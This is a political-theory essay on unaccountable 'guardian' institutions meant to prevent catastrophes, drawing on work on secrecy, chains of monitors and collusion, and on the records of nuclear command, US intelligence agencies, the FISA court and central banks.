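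The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982) that secrecy can damage the judgement of the people who practise it. When they shut out criticism, they tend to hold on to stereotyped and mistaken beliefs. Even honest guardians would face this problem. Dahl's planners, whose work was at least partly public, overlooked an emergency power supply, and a hidden body would have even fewer people to point out such mistakes.

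Secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping. If the CDC told nobody about its new virus, a company with a suitable drug would not know to offer it. Pozen adds that the CDC may be the best judge of how an announcement would affect public health, but it has no special skill at weighing panic against people's chance to protect themselves. If it kept the virus secret even from the White House and Congress, it would be making that choice for everyone.

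Privacy can improve a discussion, however. James Madison thought the delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 were more willing to change their minds because they met behind closed doors. Research on central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage suggests that experts are less likely to disagree with a respected colleague if the public will read their remarks. But people knew that Madison's convention was meeting, and the delegates published their proposal before it took effect. As Pozen says of the Supreme Court's private conferences, officials can speak frankly even if outsiders know they are making a decision, as long as outsiders don't know who said what.

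Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about artificial intelligence in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task. He argued that if a company built one in secret, only a small group of insiders could work on making it safe, and most of the experts who might spot a mistake would not know what to look for. Secrecy would also concentrate power, because a few executives and officials would control the system before anyone else could object.

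The usual argument for secrecy is that openness would help rivals and thieves, and might speed up a race to build such systems. Kokotajlo once worried about this, but he came to expect that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public did not. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from most Americans but not from Soviet spies. Better security might do more to stop spies, so the claim that rivals would find out anyway is not decisive. Still, the need for security is a poor reason to hide a system's existence, because a company can guard the files and methods someone would need to copy the system while telling the public what it can do and how well its safety tests have gone.

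### Secrets the public can agree to

The political theorist Dennis Thompson takes a middle position in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He starts from the dilemma that citizens cannot hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about, yet some policies that citizens may want would work badly, or not at all, if officials made them public. Officials could reduce the conflict by publishing the details later, but by then the harm may be done and the officials responsible may have retired. They could also publish part of a policy and hide the rest. In either case, somebody has to decide what to hide and for how long.

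Thompson's solution is to let officials keep a particular secret if citizens and their representatives have openly debated and approved the practice of keeping such secrets. He calls this second-order publicity. The public decides what kinds of secret are acceptable, who may keep them and when they must be revealed, and can later change its mind. For example, drivers do not know which unmarked cars belong to the police, but they know that some do, and a legislature can forbid the practice. Thompson's test requires officials to defend the secrecy to a real public, whereas Kant's depends on whether they could announce a principle.

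Pozen considers it a victory for democracy, not just a concession to necessity, when officials keep a secret faithfully under such a mandate and accept review afterwards. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska develops a related idea of Thompson's in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). When a legislature gives people a right to see government documents, it must also decide which documents to exempt, so the same authority can justify both openness and some secrecy.

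The Pandemic Office could meet Thompson's standard for its operations. A law could allow surprise inspections, let the Office keep the targets secret beforehand, and require it to publish them a year later. Some of its policies could meet the standard too. For example, the public could know that the Office screens DNA orders above a certain length, while only the Office and a court know the length. The legislature could reconsider this arrangement every two years.

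Other policies would fail, including a secret plan to sink infected ships, because nobody has agreed that the Office may keep secrets of that kind. The American telephone records programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 had a similar problem. Americans knew that the National Security Agency existed and could read the law it relied on, but they did not know that a secret court had interpreted that law to let the agency collect records of most Americans' calls. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, points out that the agency's surveillance relied on assumptions about danger and privacy that reasonable citizens dispute, and that secrecy prevented them from debating those assumptions.

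A body that hides its existence cannot meet the standard, because people cannot debate the terms for an office they have never heard of. A defender might propose a more general permission, in which a parliament openly allows the government to create agencies it will not name. The United States runs some military and intelligence programmes whose existence is classified, and its agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. However, the public knows about these practices and a legislature can end them. Outsiders could abolish a hidden agency created on those terms, so it would not be a guardian institution. If they could not abolish it, it would have gone beyond anything the public had agreed to.

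Thompson concedes that some policies would fail if the public knew about the secrecy even in general terms. His solution also relies on somebody checking the secrets. In The Monkey Cage's *Trump says that classified leaks are devastating America* (2017), the political theorist Rahul Sagar points out that citizens can send representatives to inspect what officials are hiding, but the representatives often disagree about whether they have found wrongdoing. Citizens then have to choose whom to trust without seeing the evidence. This is a serious weakness, especially for a body that succeeds when a catastrophe doesn't happen. But citizens who hear conflicting reports at least know there is something to investigate.

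A defender of hidden guardians could still argue that survival matters more than public consent. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project in this way, calling self-preservation the most fundamental business of democratic government. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska objects that if a big enough danger suspends the normal rules, officials can argue after each new threat that the threshold should be lower. The British government used a power meant for exceptional cases when it vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner warned that if ministers kept using the veto this way, requests for important minutes would always count as exceptional.

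Mokrosinska accepts that a community may later have no reason, all things considered, to regret an unauthorised secret. She calls this vindication, a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen, and says that it does not give officials the authority they lacked when they acted. The American government revealed the Manhattan Project in August 1945, and people have been able to debate its secrecy since. They could never have that debate about a guardian that stayed hidden for ever.

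## Who oversees the overseers?

Thompson's answer to the problem of secrecy relies on inspectors who can see what the public cannot, so the public has to trust the inspectors. The best-known statement of this difficulty comes from a joke about adultery in Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a misogynistic Roman poem written around the start of the second century. Juvenal reports his old friends' advice to lock up one's wife, then asks who will guard the guards, since a clever wife will start her affairs with them.

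A longer version of the passage, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, explains how she does it. The guards accept sex as a bribe and keep quiet because they are now guilty too. Scholars dispute whether Juvenal wrote these lines, but they make it clearer that the guards fail because they collude with the person they are supposed to be watching, not because they are inattentive.

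Plato's characters were less worried than Juvenal about who guards the guardians. When Socrates says in the *Republic* that guardians must not get drunk, Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted the two views and asked which was right.

Suppose people fear that the Pandemic Office takes bribes from laboratories, so they set up an inspectorate to watch it. The inspectorate could take bribes too, so it needs a second inspectorate, which needs a third. The number of inspectors is finite, so the chain must stop somewhere, and the last inspectors are unchecked. If they are corrupt, everyone below them can be corrupt too. With a pure guardian institution, the chain stops at the guardian itself.

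### Hurwicz's ways out

Hurwicz thought this regress was possible but not inevitable. Economists look for rules under which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Some had assumed such rules would enforce themselves, but Hurwicz objected that they counted only legal moves. A taxpayer can fill in a form honestly in several ways, but can also lie. The true game, as he called it, includes illegal moves, and rules hold only if following them is more attractive than breaking them in that game.

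Oversight does not require an infinite line of guards. Some rules need no guards, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit when spikes will slash the tyres of anyone who tries. Other rules depend on people Hurwicz called intervenors, who have enough influence and conscience to stop corruption. He thought such people were rare, and gave some judges as an example.

Self-interest can also be enough to make overseers act against corruption. In one case he described, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting and had them arrested. The sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Where supervisors are elected, voters can remove those who tolerate corruption, so the chain of oversight ends with the people the guards are supposed to protect.

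Most of these remedies would do little for a guardian institution. Spikes can enforce a rule about exits, but they can't make anyone judge risks honestly. The officials who ran the sting hoped for promotion and feared blame, whereas the members of the Pandemic Office serve for life and answer to nobody, including voters. That leaves the intervenors, and relying on them means hoping, as Glaucon did, that the guardians will be good people.

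Hurwicz also imagined joining the chain into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This takes only three people and leaves nobody unwatched. But it works only if being watched makes the guards honest, and they could instead agree to split the treasure.

### When guards can make deals

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models how bribery would affect a chain of monitors who care only about money. The first monitor can pay to investigate a suspect, and then either accuses the suspect or reports finding nothing. If there is an accusation, a second monitor can investigate whether the first had any evidence, a third can investigate the second, and so on. Any monitor who discovers wrongdoing can take a bribe to hide it.

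Suppose the fine for the original crime is $100. The culprit would pay up to $100 to avoid it, so the first monitor will report the truth only if his reward is at least $100. But that reward also tempts him to accuse people without investigating. If a false accuser has a 90 per cent chance of being accused in turn, deterring him takes a fine of about $111. He would pay up to $111 to escape that fine, so the second monitor's reward must be at least $111, and deterring that monitor from lying takes a fine of $123. The reward reaches about $17,000 by the fiftieth monitor and about $3.4 million by the hundredth.

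No society can pay rewards that grow without limit, and Strulovici proved that if rewards are capped and investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, truthful monitoring is impossible anywhere in the chain. A monitor has no reason to investigate before accusing someone if nobody will honestly check the accusation. The same is then true of the monitor before him, and so on back to the first. Strulovici thinks Hurwicz's circle is also vulnerable, partly because its members indirectly control their own monitors.

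Hardly any real investigation would go through fifty rounds, and most people have some conscience. Strulovici concludes that institutions need ethical behaviour as well as material incentives. He also notes that putting several monitors at each level might make collusion harder. His result is a good reason not to rely on a single line of inspectors, but it does not show that oversight must fail.

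### Secret tests

A monitor may also not bother to look. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; revised version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without looking.

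Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports no mismatch. Bob now has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

He works out the payments for a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Effort costs each of them the equivalent of $1. Suppose the owner secretly tells Friday to work 90 per cent of the time and shirk the other 10 per cent. Friday gets paid only when Robinson confirms that he worked as instructed. Robinson, who does not know the instruction, gets $1.11 (1/0.9) for correctly reporting work, $10 (1/0.1) for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing if his report doesn't match the instruction.

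If Robinson checks, he is always right and earns an average of 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10, or $2, which leaves $1 after the cost of his effort. Without checking, he also earns $1 on average, whether he always reports work (0.9 × $1.11) or always reports shirking (0.1 × $10). He loses nothing by doing his job, and slightly higher payments would make him prefer it. The drawback is that rare tests need large rewards. If Friday is told to shirk only 1 per cent of the time, Robinson has to be paid $100 for spotting it.

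A parliament could test the Pandemic Office's staff by ordering harmless DNA that resembles a dangerous virus, and withhold a bonus from anyone who let the order through. Airport managers run a similar test when they add images of bombs to the X-ray pictures that screeners check.

The scheme requires a principal, someone outside the relationship who sets the tests, keeps them secret and reliably pays what she promised. Rahman explains why neither man could take her place. If Robinson had to pay Friday's wages himself, he would never confirm that Friday had worked. If Friday had to pay Robinson, he would disobey his secret instruction to make Robinson's report wrong. The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion, since Friday could tell Robinson what the principal had told him to do.

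The head of a guardian institution could test her staff in this way, but nobody could test her. If another body could set her tests and cut off her funding when she failed them, that body would be the supreme authority, and people would have to ask who tested it.

### The ruler's inner circle

In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) examines what keeps officials honest when no higher authority exists. He starts from a result of Gary Becker and George Stigler. To deter an official from abusing power, the rewards she would lose if caught must be worth at least the profit from the abuse divided by the chance of discovery. Suppose a member of the Pandemic Office could make $10 million by secretly exempting a company from the flu ban, with a 5 per cent chance of discovery. To deter her, the job would have to be worth at least $200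 million to her.

Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the cost by making officials pay for their posts in advance and refunding the payment if they retire with a clean record. Myerson points out that this would tempt whoever controls appointments to convict honest officials, keep their money and sell their posts again.

Myerson thinks a leader is restrained by the small group of supporters he depends on. If the others see him cheat one of them, they will stop trusting his promises and may rebel. In Myerson's view, this is why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils in which high officials could see how the ruler treated their colleagues. His earlier paper, *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), used game theory to show that a leader can recruit more support by organising supporters into a court that could bring him down.

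So there can be a real check at the very top without an outside principal, but it mainly protects insiders. Courtiers have a strong reason to punish a leader who cheats courtiers, but much less reason to punish one who cheats the public, especially if they share the profits. The Pandemic Office could give every member a fair hearing before dismissing them and still treat everyone outside it badly.

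### Fifty quiet years

Outsiders can tell very little about a guardian from its results, because catastrophe may fail to occur whether or not the guardian is effective. Suppose that without effective protection there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be certain under a perfect guardian, but the chance would still be 60.5 per cent (0.99^50) under a useless one.

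Someone who at first thought the guardian equally likely to be perfect or useless should, after fifty years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it is perfect at 1/(1 + 0.605), or about 62 per cent. That is a rise of only 12 percentage points, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 293 quiet years in total. A guardian that halved the risk would be even harder to tell from a useless one, because the chance of fifty quiet years would be 78 per cent with the first and 60.5 per cent with the second.

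The Office would also have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. If it persuaded people that the risk was 5 per cent a year, they would think a useless guardian had only about an 8 per cent chance of fifty quiet years, so that record would raise their confidence in the Office to 93 per cent. A bigger perceived threat would also justify a bigger budget. Nobody could detect the exaggeration from the quiet years, because a perfect guardian would have a clean record whatever the true risk was. An honest Office might exaggerate too, if the people who chose to work there were the ones who already feared pandemics most.

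Auditors can learn more from frequent small events than from rare disasters. They could look at how many test orders the Office missed, how often it raised false alarms, and how it handled minor leaks. A count of foiled plots would be less useful if the Office decided what counted as a plot.

Staff often know more than any auditor, but they may be afraid to speak. If auditors investigate only after somebody complains, a director can treat every investigation as proof of a complaint and punish whoever might have made it. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) recommend that auditors sometimes investigate when nobody has complained and sometimes leave a complaint alone, so that the director cannot be sure anyone complained. Auditors would miss some wrongdoing, but staff could report more safely. The scheme also requires auditors whom the director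 cannot dismiss.

### Founders and heirs

Even a perfect system of audits would need people to run it, and somebody has to choose the first guardians. Myerson argues that a constitution is incomplete until its first officeholders have been chosen, and he considers the particular men who founded the American republic as essential to its constitution as the text. American voters could replace those men's successors, but people under a guardian institution would have no such chance.

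If the guardians then choose their own successors, small biases can grow. The political theorist Samuel Bagg makes this argument in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* against Daniel Bell, who defends "political meritocracy", a system partly modelled on China's in which leaders rise by merit instead of by election. Bagg compares this system with science and with the civil service of a democracy. Leading scientists also choose their successors and pass on their prejudices, but science has many centres, so dissenters can find support somewhere. Most scientific questions also have little effect on who gets money and power. Civil servants do handle questions that affect this, but voters can replace the politicians above them. A self-selecting government has neither rival centres nor voters who can replace its leaders, and its influence over who gets money and power gives people a strong reason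 to try to capture it.

Capture can begin with appointments, without any bribery. Suppose the Pandemic Office's founders worry more than most scientists do about laboratory accidents. They will probably think that candidates who share this worry have better judgement. After a few rounds of appointments, there may be nobody left in the Office who thinks the flu ban is too strict, and a company that profits from the ban will easily find allies there. An ambitious director could also remove her critics by judging that they lack merit.

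*Avoiding Capture*, a review of Bagg's 2024 book on the subject, reports his view that people can recognise capture without agreeing on a full theory of the public interest. They need to see a pattern of results that favours one group at others' expense, and a plausible account of how that group used public power to get them. One example is a construction firm that makes huge profits without building a working railway. The test is sensible for railways but harder to apply to a guardian, because a captured guardian might have the same uneventful record as an honest one.

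Good founders can lose control of what comes after them. The four Roman emperors from Nerva to Antoninus Pius all died without a surviving son, and adopted heirs succeeded them, with generally good results. The next emperor, Marcus Aurelius, was a Stoic philosopher and about as close as Rome came to Plato's ideal ruler. But his son Commodus succeeded him and proved so cruel and erratic that members of his own household had him murdered.

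A small risk at each succession also adds up. Suppose good guardians have a 90 per cent chance of choosing good successors, while bad guardians always choose bad ones. After ten successions, the chance that the guardians are still good is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If good guardians chose well 95 per cent of the time, it would be about 60 per cent. Now suppose the public also replaces good leaders with bad ones 10 per cent of the time, but replaces bad leaders with good ones 50 per cent of the time. In the long run it will have good leaders about 83 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how the ability to recover from a bad choice can matter more than skill in making a good one.

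Bagg accepts that special interests often capture democratic governments too, sometimes for a long time, but he claims that elections make recovery easier. That is plausible where elections are free, though it depends on voters noticing what has gone wrong, which would be hard with a body whose failures are rare and whose files are secret.

### Rivals in place of superiors

In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay urging Americans to ratify their constitution, James Madison proposed giving each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others, rather than relying on one last trustworthy guard. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also argued that each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members and should not control their pay.

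This reduces the problem of collusion, because rivals may gain more from exposing a crime than from hiding it. If each of three independent bodies had a 30 per cent chance of covering up a scandal, the chance of all three doing so would be under 3 per cent. But that assumes they are independent. Three councils of life members who had the same training and depended on the public's fear of pandemics might compete for prestige and still agree to hide a mistake that embarrassed them all. Madison himself considered dependence on the people the main control on government, and rivalry between branches an additional precaution.

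Bagg applies the idea to the whole world by comparing a centralised world government under democratic control with a loose coalition of democratic states or cities that cooperate only on particular problems. He prefers the coalition because he thinks even a small chance of hostile forces capturing the world government is too great a risk to humanity's future. Bostrom would reply that such a coalition looks much like the semi-anarchic world that he thinks may not survive. If one member let a lethal virus escape, the others' independence would not protect them.

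Dividing power is not enough by itself. Bagg notes that many oligarchies have had several centres of power. *Avoiding Capture* adds that division can make capture easier, citing Frances McCall Rosenbluth and Ian Shapiro's argument that the United States' fragmented government and weak parties give special interests more openings. An industry that wants to stop a safety rule may need to win over only one of the bodies that must approve it.

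### The cost of a veto

The old Polish parliament is an extreme case. From the mid-seventeenth century, any one deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. The rule was supposed to protect liberty, but foreign powers bribed deputies to use it. Poland could not reform its army or finances in time, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

Vetoes do more harm in emergencies. Suppose three bodies, deciding independently, must all approve a quarantine, and each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified one in time. The chance that all three do so is only 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of justified quarantines will come too late or not at all. If any one body could act alone, that would almost never happen. But if each body also had a 5 per cent chance of ordering a quarantine without good reason, the chance of at least one doing so would be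 about 14 per cent.

Delay can be as harmful as refusal. If infections double every three days, they will grow about tenfold during ten days of argument. The other bodies could limit this harm by reviewing emergency orders afterwards, as Congress reviewed Lincoln's, and using their vetoes only on decisions that can wait, such as who should lead the Office.

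## How have real bodies insulated from the public performed?

No guardian institution is known to exist, so the best evidence comes from bodies that governments have partly insulated from the public, some of which have long records.

| Body | Task | What insulated it | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Deter a nuclear attack, or answer one | Secret plans and very short deadlines | Voters, though probably not after a nuclear war |
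| American intelligence agencies | Find spies and prevent political violence | Secrecy, and overseers who rarely asked questions | The President, Congress and the courts |
| Central banks | Keep prices stable | Fixed terms and freedom from political orders | The legislature, or for the European Central Bank all the member states together |
| Offices for future generations | Speak for people not yet born | Fixed terms and a right to information | The legislature |
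| Roman dictator | Deal with one emergency | Command over every other official | Hardly anyone for up to six months, then his successors |

### Nuclear command

In every nuclear-armed state whose arrangements are known, the executive controls the decision to use the weapons. Usually one president or prime minister decides, with at most a handful of other people, mainly military officers, as a check. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren distinguishes between conflicts with democracy caused by the weapons themselves and those caused by the strategies governments have chosen.

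The usual reason for letting one person decide whether to use nuclear weapons is that missiles can arrive within minutes. But only retaliation is that urgent. American officials estimated in 1985 that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. That is long enough to consult some legislators or judges in confidence. Even retaliation can often wait, because submarines should survive a first attack and could fire weeks later. India has chosen a strategy of delayed retaliation.

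It is harder to ensure that someone with the authority to give the order survives. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort", which submarine commanders open after a nuclear attack. France seems to have a plan to pass the power to an official in the provinces. These arrangements allow a slower response, but the public does not know what the letters say or who the French official is. If an elected leader has to decide instead, they may have to do so before the missiles land, with no time to consult anyone else.

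Deterrence also gives leaders a reason to hide their intentions. Suppose most voters want to threaten retaliation but never carry it out. A candidate who openly agreed with them would weaken the threat. Candidates who would not retaliate therefore have to sound like those who would, and voters can't tell which kind they are electing. Van Buuren thinks a state could avoid this by relying on the mere existence of its weapons to deter attackers, though people may find it hard to be confident that this will work.

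Some nuclear secrecy has little to do with strategy. American officials denied accidents and greatly understated what the weapons cost. The United States is the most open of the nuclear states, yet it declassifies nuclear documents after an average of 57 years, when most of the officials responsible are dead.

Nuclear weapons would conflict with democracy in other ways whatever strategy a state chose. Conventional wars need soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to take part, but a few people can fight a nuclear war before anybody else has time to object. The war may then destroy the courts and parliaments that would have judged them. It would also harm people worldwide who had no vote on it. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that governments could make their nuclear policies much more democratic.

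This makes nuclear command a poor model for other bodies that try to prevent catastrophes. Its hardest conflicts with democracy to avoid arise because nuclear weapons can kill millions of people within minutes of an order. A body that inspects laboratories or bans experiments seldom has to act that fast, and a parliament would usually survive its mistakes and be able to correct them.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but there have been alarming mistakes in nuclear command besides the ones Dahl described. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the warning was false. The years without nuclear war are also weak evidence that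 the risk is low, just as quiet years would be for the Pandemic Office. Even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years would have been about 44 per cent.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority. The first version came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. They wanted the authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, because they doubted that inspectors could reliably tell whether a national plant was peaceful. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would itself be a warning.

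President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. Under his version, announced in June 1946, states that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would keep its bombs until an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before working out the controls, and it insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

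The historian Campbell Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that neither government would accept real international control. The Soviet Union had already started a bomb project, as the Americans knew. If Stalin had agreed to the plan, institutions dominated by the West could have punished his country without his being able to veto it. American leaders had recently discovered Soviet spies in their own bomb project, and they feared giving up their weapons only to find that the Soviet Union had secretly built some. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would be too weak. In Craig's view, Baruch's terms let the United States blame Moscow for a failure that both sides preferred.

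Baruch had a good reason to remove the veto, because a state that could veto its own punishment would have little to fear from breaking the rules. But without a veto, the Soviet Union would have been subject to an authority it could neither block nor remove, much as the public is subject to a guardian institution.

Craig thinks that only a world state with all the nuclear weapons could reliably end the danger, and that states will reject one if a rival dominates it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney prefers a world federation with divided powers, partly because nobody could stop a world state if it began killing its own citizens. Craig replies that undemocratic nuclear powers would see such a federation as American rule. One failed negotiation with Stalin does not prove that such an agreement is impossible. But the dispute about what should come first could easily happen again with another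 technology. The leading state will want proof that the others are not cheating before it gives up its lead, and the others will not want to submit to inspection while it still has one.

### Intelligence services

Unlike Baruch's authority, the American intelligence agencies had the chance to abuse their powers. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated them in 1975 and 1976 and found that they had gone far beyond their job at home, which was to catch foreign spies and prevent political violence.

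The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975. At one point the FBI had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The FBI also investigated the NAACP, the main black civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had connections with the Communist Party, although a report in the first year had found that the NAACP tended to avoid communists.

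The FBI also tried to damage people it considered dangerous. In a programme called COINTELPRO, agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which could have got them killed. They sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers took as a demand that he kill himself. In one document, the FBI justified targeting King by saying that he might abandon non-violence.

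A former official who had coordinated a plan for more illegal surveillance in 1970 told the Church Committee that investigators might begin with a young person carrying a bomb, move on to one carrying a placard, and end up with one whose car had a sticker for the opposing candidate. In every part of its investigation, the committee found that surveillance tended to expand in this way.

This surveillance prevented little crime. The committee credited the agencies with catching some foreign agents and preventing some serious violence. But of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, only 1.3 per cent, or about 230, led to a conviction. The FBI learned of any activity in advance, legal or illegal, in only about 2 per cent of them.

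Presidents and attorneys general could have used their authority over the agencies to stop the abuses, Congress could have withheld funding, and victims could have sued if they had known what was happening. But every President from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon allowed the agencies to collect political information, and some asked for it. Because they benefited, they had a reason not to intervene. The agencies also deceived their superiors. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and CIA signed a document telling Nixon that the illegal opening of mail had stopped, although the CIA was still doing it.

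The first big exposure came in March 1971, when activists broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent stolen files to newspapers. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO the next month. In December 1974, the *New York Times* reported on the CIA's domestic spying, and official inquiries followed. However, the agencies deserve some credit for correcting themselves. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford set up to investigate the CIA, found that the agency had gone far towards ending these activities on its own, mostly in 1973 and 1974. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and limited future FBI directors to ten years, after J. Edgar Hoover had led the bureau for 48.

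### A court that almost never refuses

In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, in which federal judges meet in secret to decide whether the government may spy on particular people for intelligence purposes. They normally hear only the government's side. According to Conor Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014), the judges received 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and denied 11. Critics took this approval rate of 99.97 per cent as proof that the court was useless.

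Clarke disagrees, arguing that government lawyers choose which requests to make. A failed request wastes their time and damages their reputation with judges they will meet again, and after thousands of cases they know what the judges will accept. A strict court could therefore approve nearly 100 per cent of requests because lawyers never send it weak ones. Judges also approved 99.93 per cent of requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. However, defendants can usually challenge an ordinary wiretap at trial, whereas most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn about it. Clarke acknowledges that ordinary wiretap hearings might be rubber stamps too.

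The approval rate also depends on what officials count. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, and the judges denied none and modified 34, or about 2 per cent. That figure leaves out changes made while a request was still a draft. The court's presiding judge reported that over three months of that year, 24.4 per cent of requests changed substantially because of the court's questions or decisions.

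Since 2015 the courts have had to publish figures that include drafts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the court denied no final applications in 2025. Counting drafts as well, the judges granted 157 of 257 applications as the government proposed them, modified 82, denied 15 in part and rejected three completely. They therefore changed or refused about 39 per cent, compared with about a quarter in 2024. Under the definitions of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, only substantive changes count as modifications, such as a shorter period of surveillance or a new duty to report back to the court.

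These figures make it hard to call the court a rubber stamp, but they don't show whether the judges received accurate information. After finding serious errors in four applications to spy on one American, the Justice Department's inspector general checked 29 approved applications from 2015 to 2019 against their supporting files. *DOJ OIG Releases Audit Report* (2021) says that FBI agents broke the fact-checking rules in all 29. Justice Department lawyers found 209 errors in these applications but considered only four material. Supporting files were wholly or partly missing for 183 of the more than 7,000 applications that the court had authorised.

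A court that hears only one side can ask good questions about an application, but it cannot tell that a fact in it is wrong unless someone checks the files. Auditors checked them here only after the scandal over the four applications.

### Double government

The legal scholar Michael Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, argues that oversight of this kind is mostly for show. He borrows from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who distinguished Britain's "dignified" institutions, such as the monarchy, from the "efficient" ones that actually governed, such as the cabinet. Glennon argues that in American national security, the President, Congress and the courts are now the dignified institutions, while several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the important decisions. If he is right, the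 United States has something close to guardianship under democratic forms, as Dahl thought it did with nuclear weapons.

Glennon's main evidence is how little changed when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. Obama had promised a new approach, and he did end torture. But he kept the prison at Guantánamo Bay open, continued the NSA's surveillance of Americans and launched six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had. Glennon thinks officials responded openly to the incentives that the political system gave them, rather than plotting to take power.

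Clifford Bob, in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, finds most of this convincing but points out that it is hard to tell the two groups apart. For example, it is unclear whether Obama went to war in Libya because officials pressed him to or because he believed in it. This affects the remedy, because a stronger President might restrain unelected officials who have too much power, but would make things worse if Presidents already have too much. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* considers the theory only partly correct, because the White House led recent policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba.

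Continuity between Presidents is weak evidence about who is in charge. A new President who reads the same reports as the last one, and fears the blame for an attack just as much, may well make the same choices freely. Presidents also have more power over the system than Glennon suggests. In May 2025, the Trump administration removed dozens of National Security Council staff. They worked directly for the President, though, and the habits of a large agency are probably harder to change. Glennon's theory is most convincing about Congress and the public, who often lack the information to object.

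### Central banks

Central banks have a better record, and there is a clear reason why insulation should help them. Suppose workers and employers expect 2 per cent inflation and agree wages on that basis. A government facing an election can cut interest rates and let inflation rise to 5 per cent. Wages lag behind prices for a while, so firms hire more people and the economy booms. But workers will expect 5 per cent next time and ask for higher wages, and the country will end up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Promising restraint doesn't help, because people know the government will be tempted again. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. A common solution is to give control of interest rates to officials who don't have to win elections.

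In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries over the period from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3 per cent inflation a year. Spain, Italy and New Zealand had some of the least independent and averaged more than 7 per cent. Central bank independence did not seem to lead to slower growth or higher unemployment.

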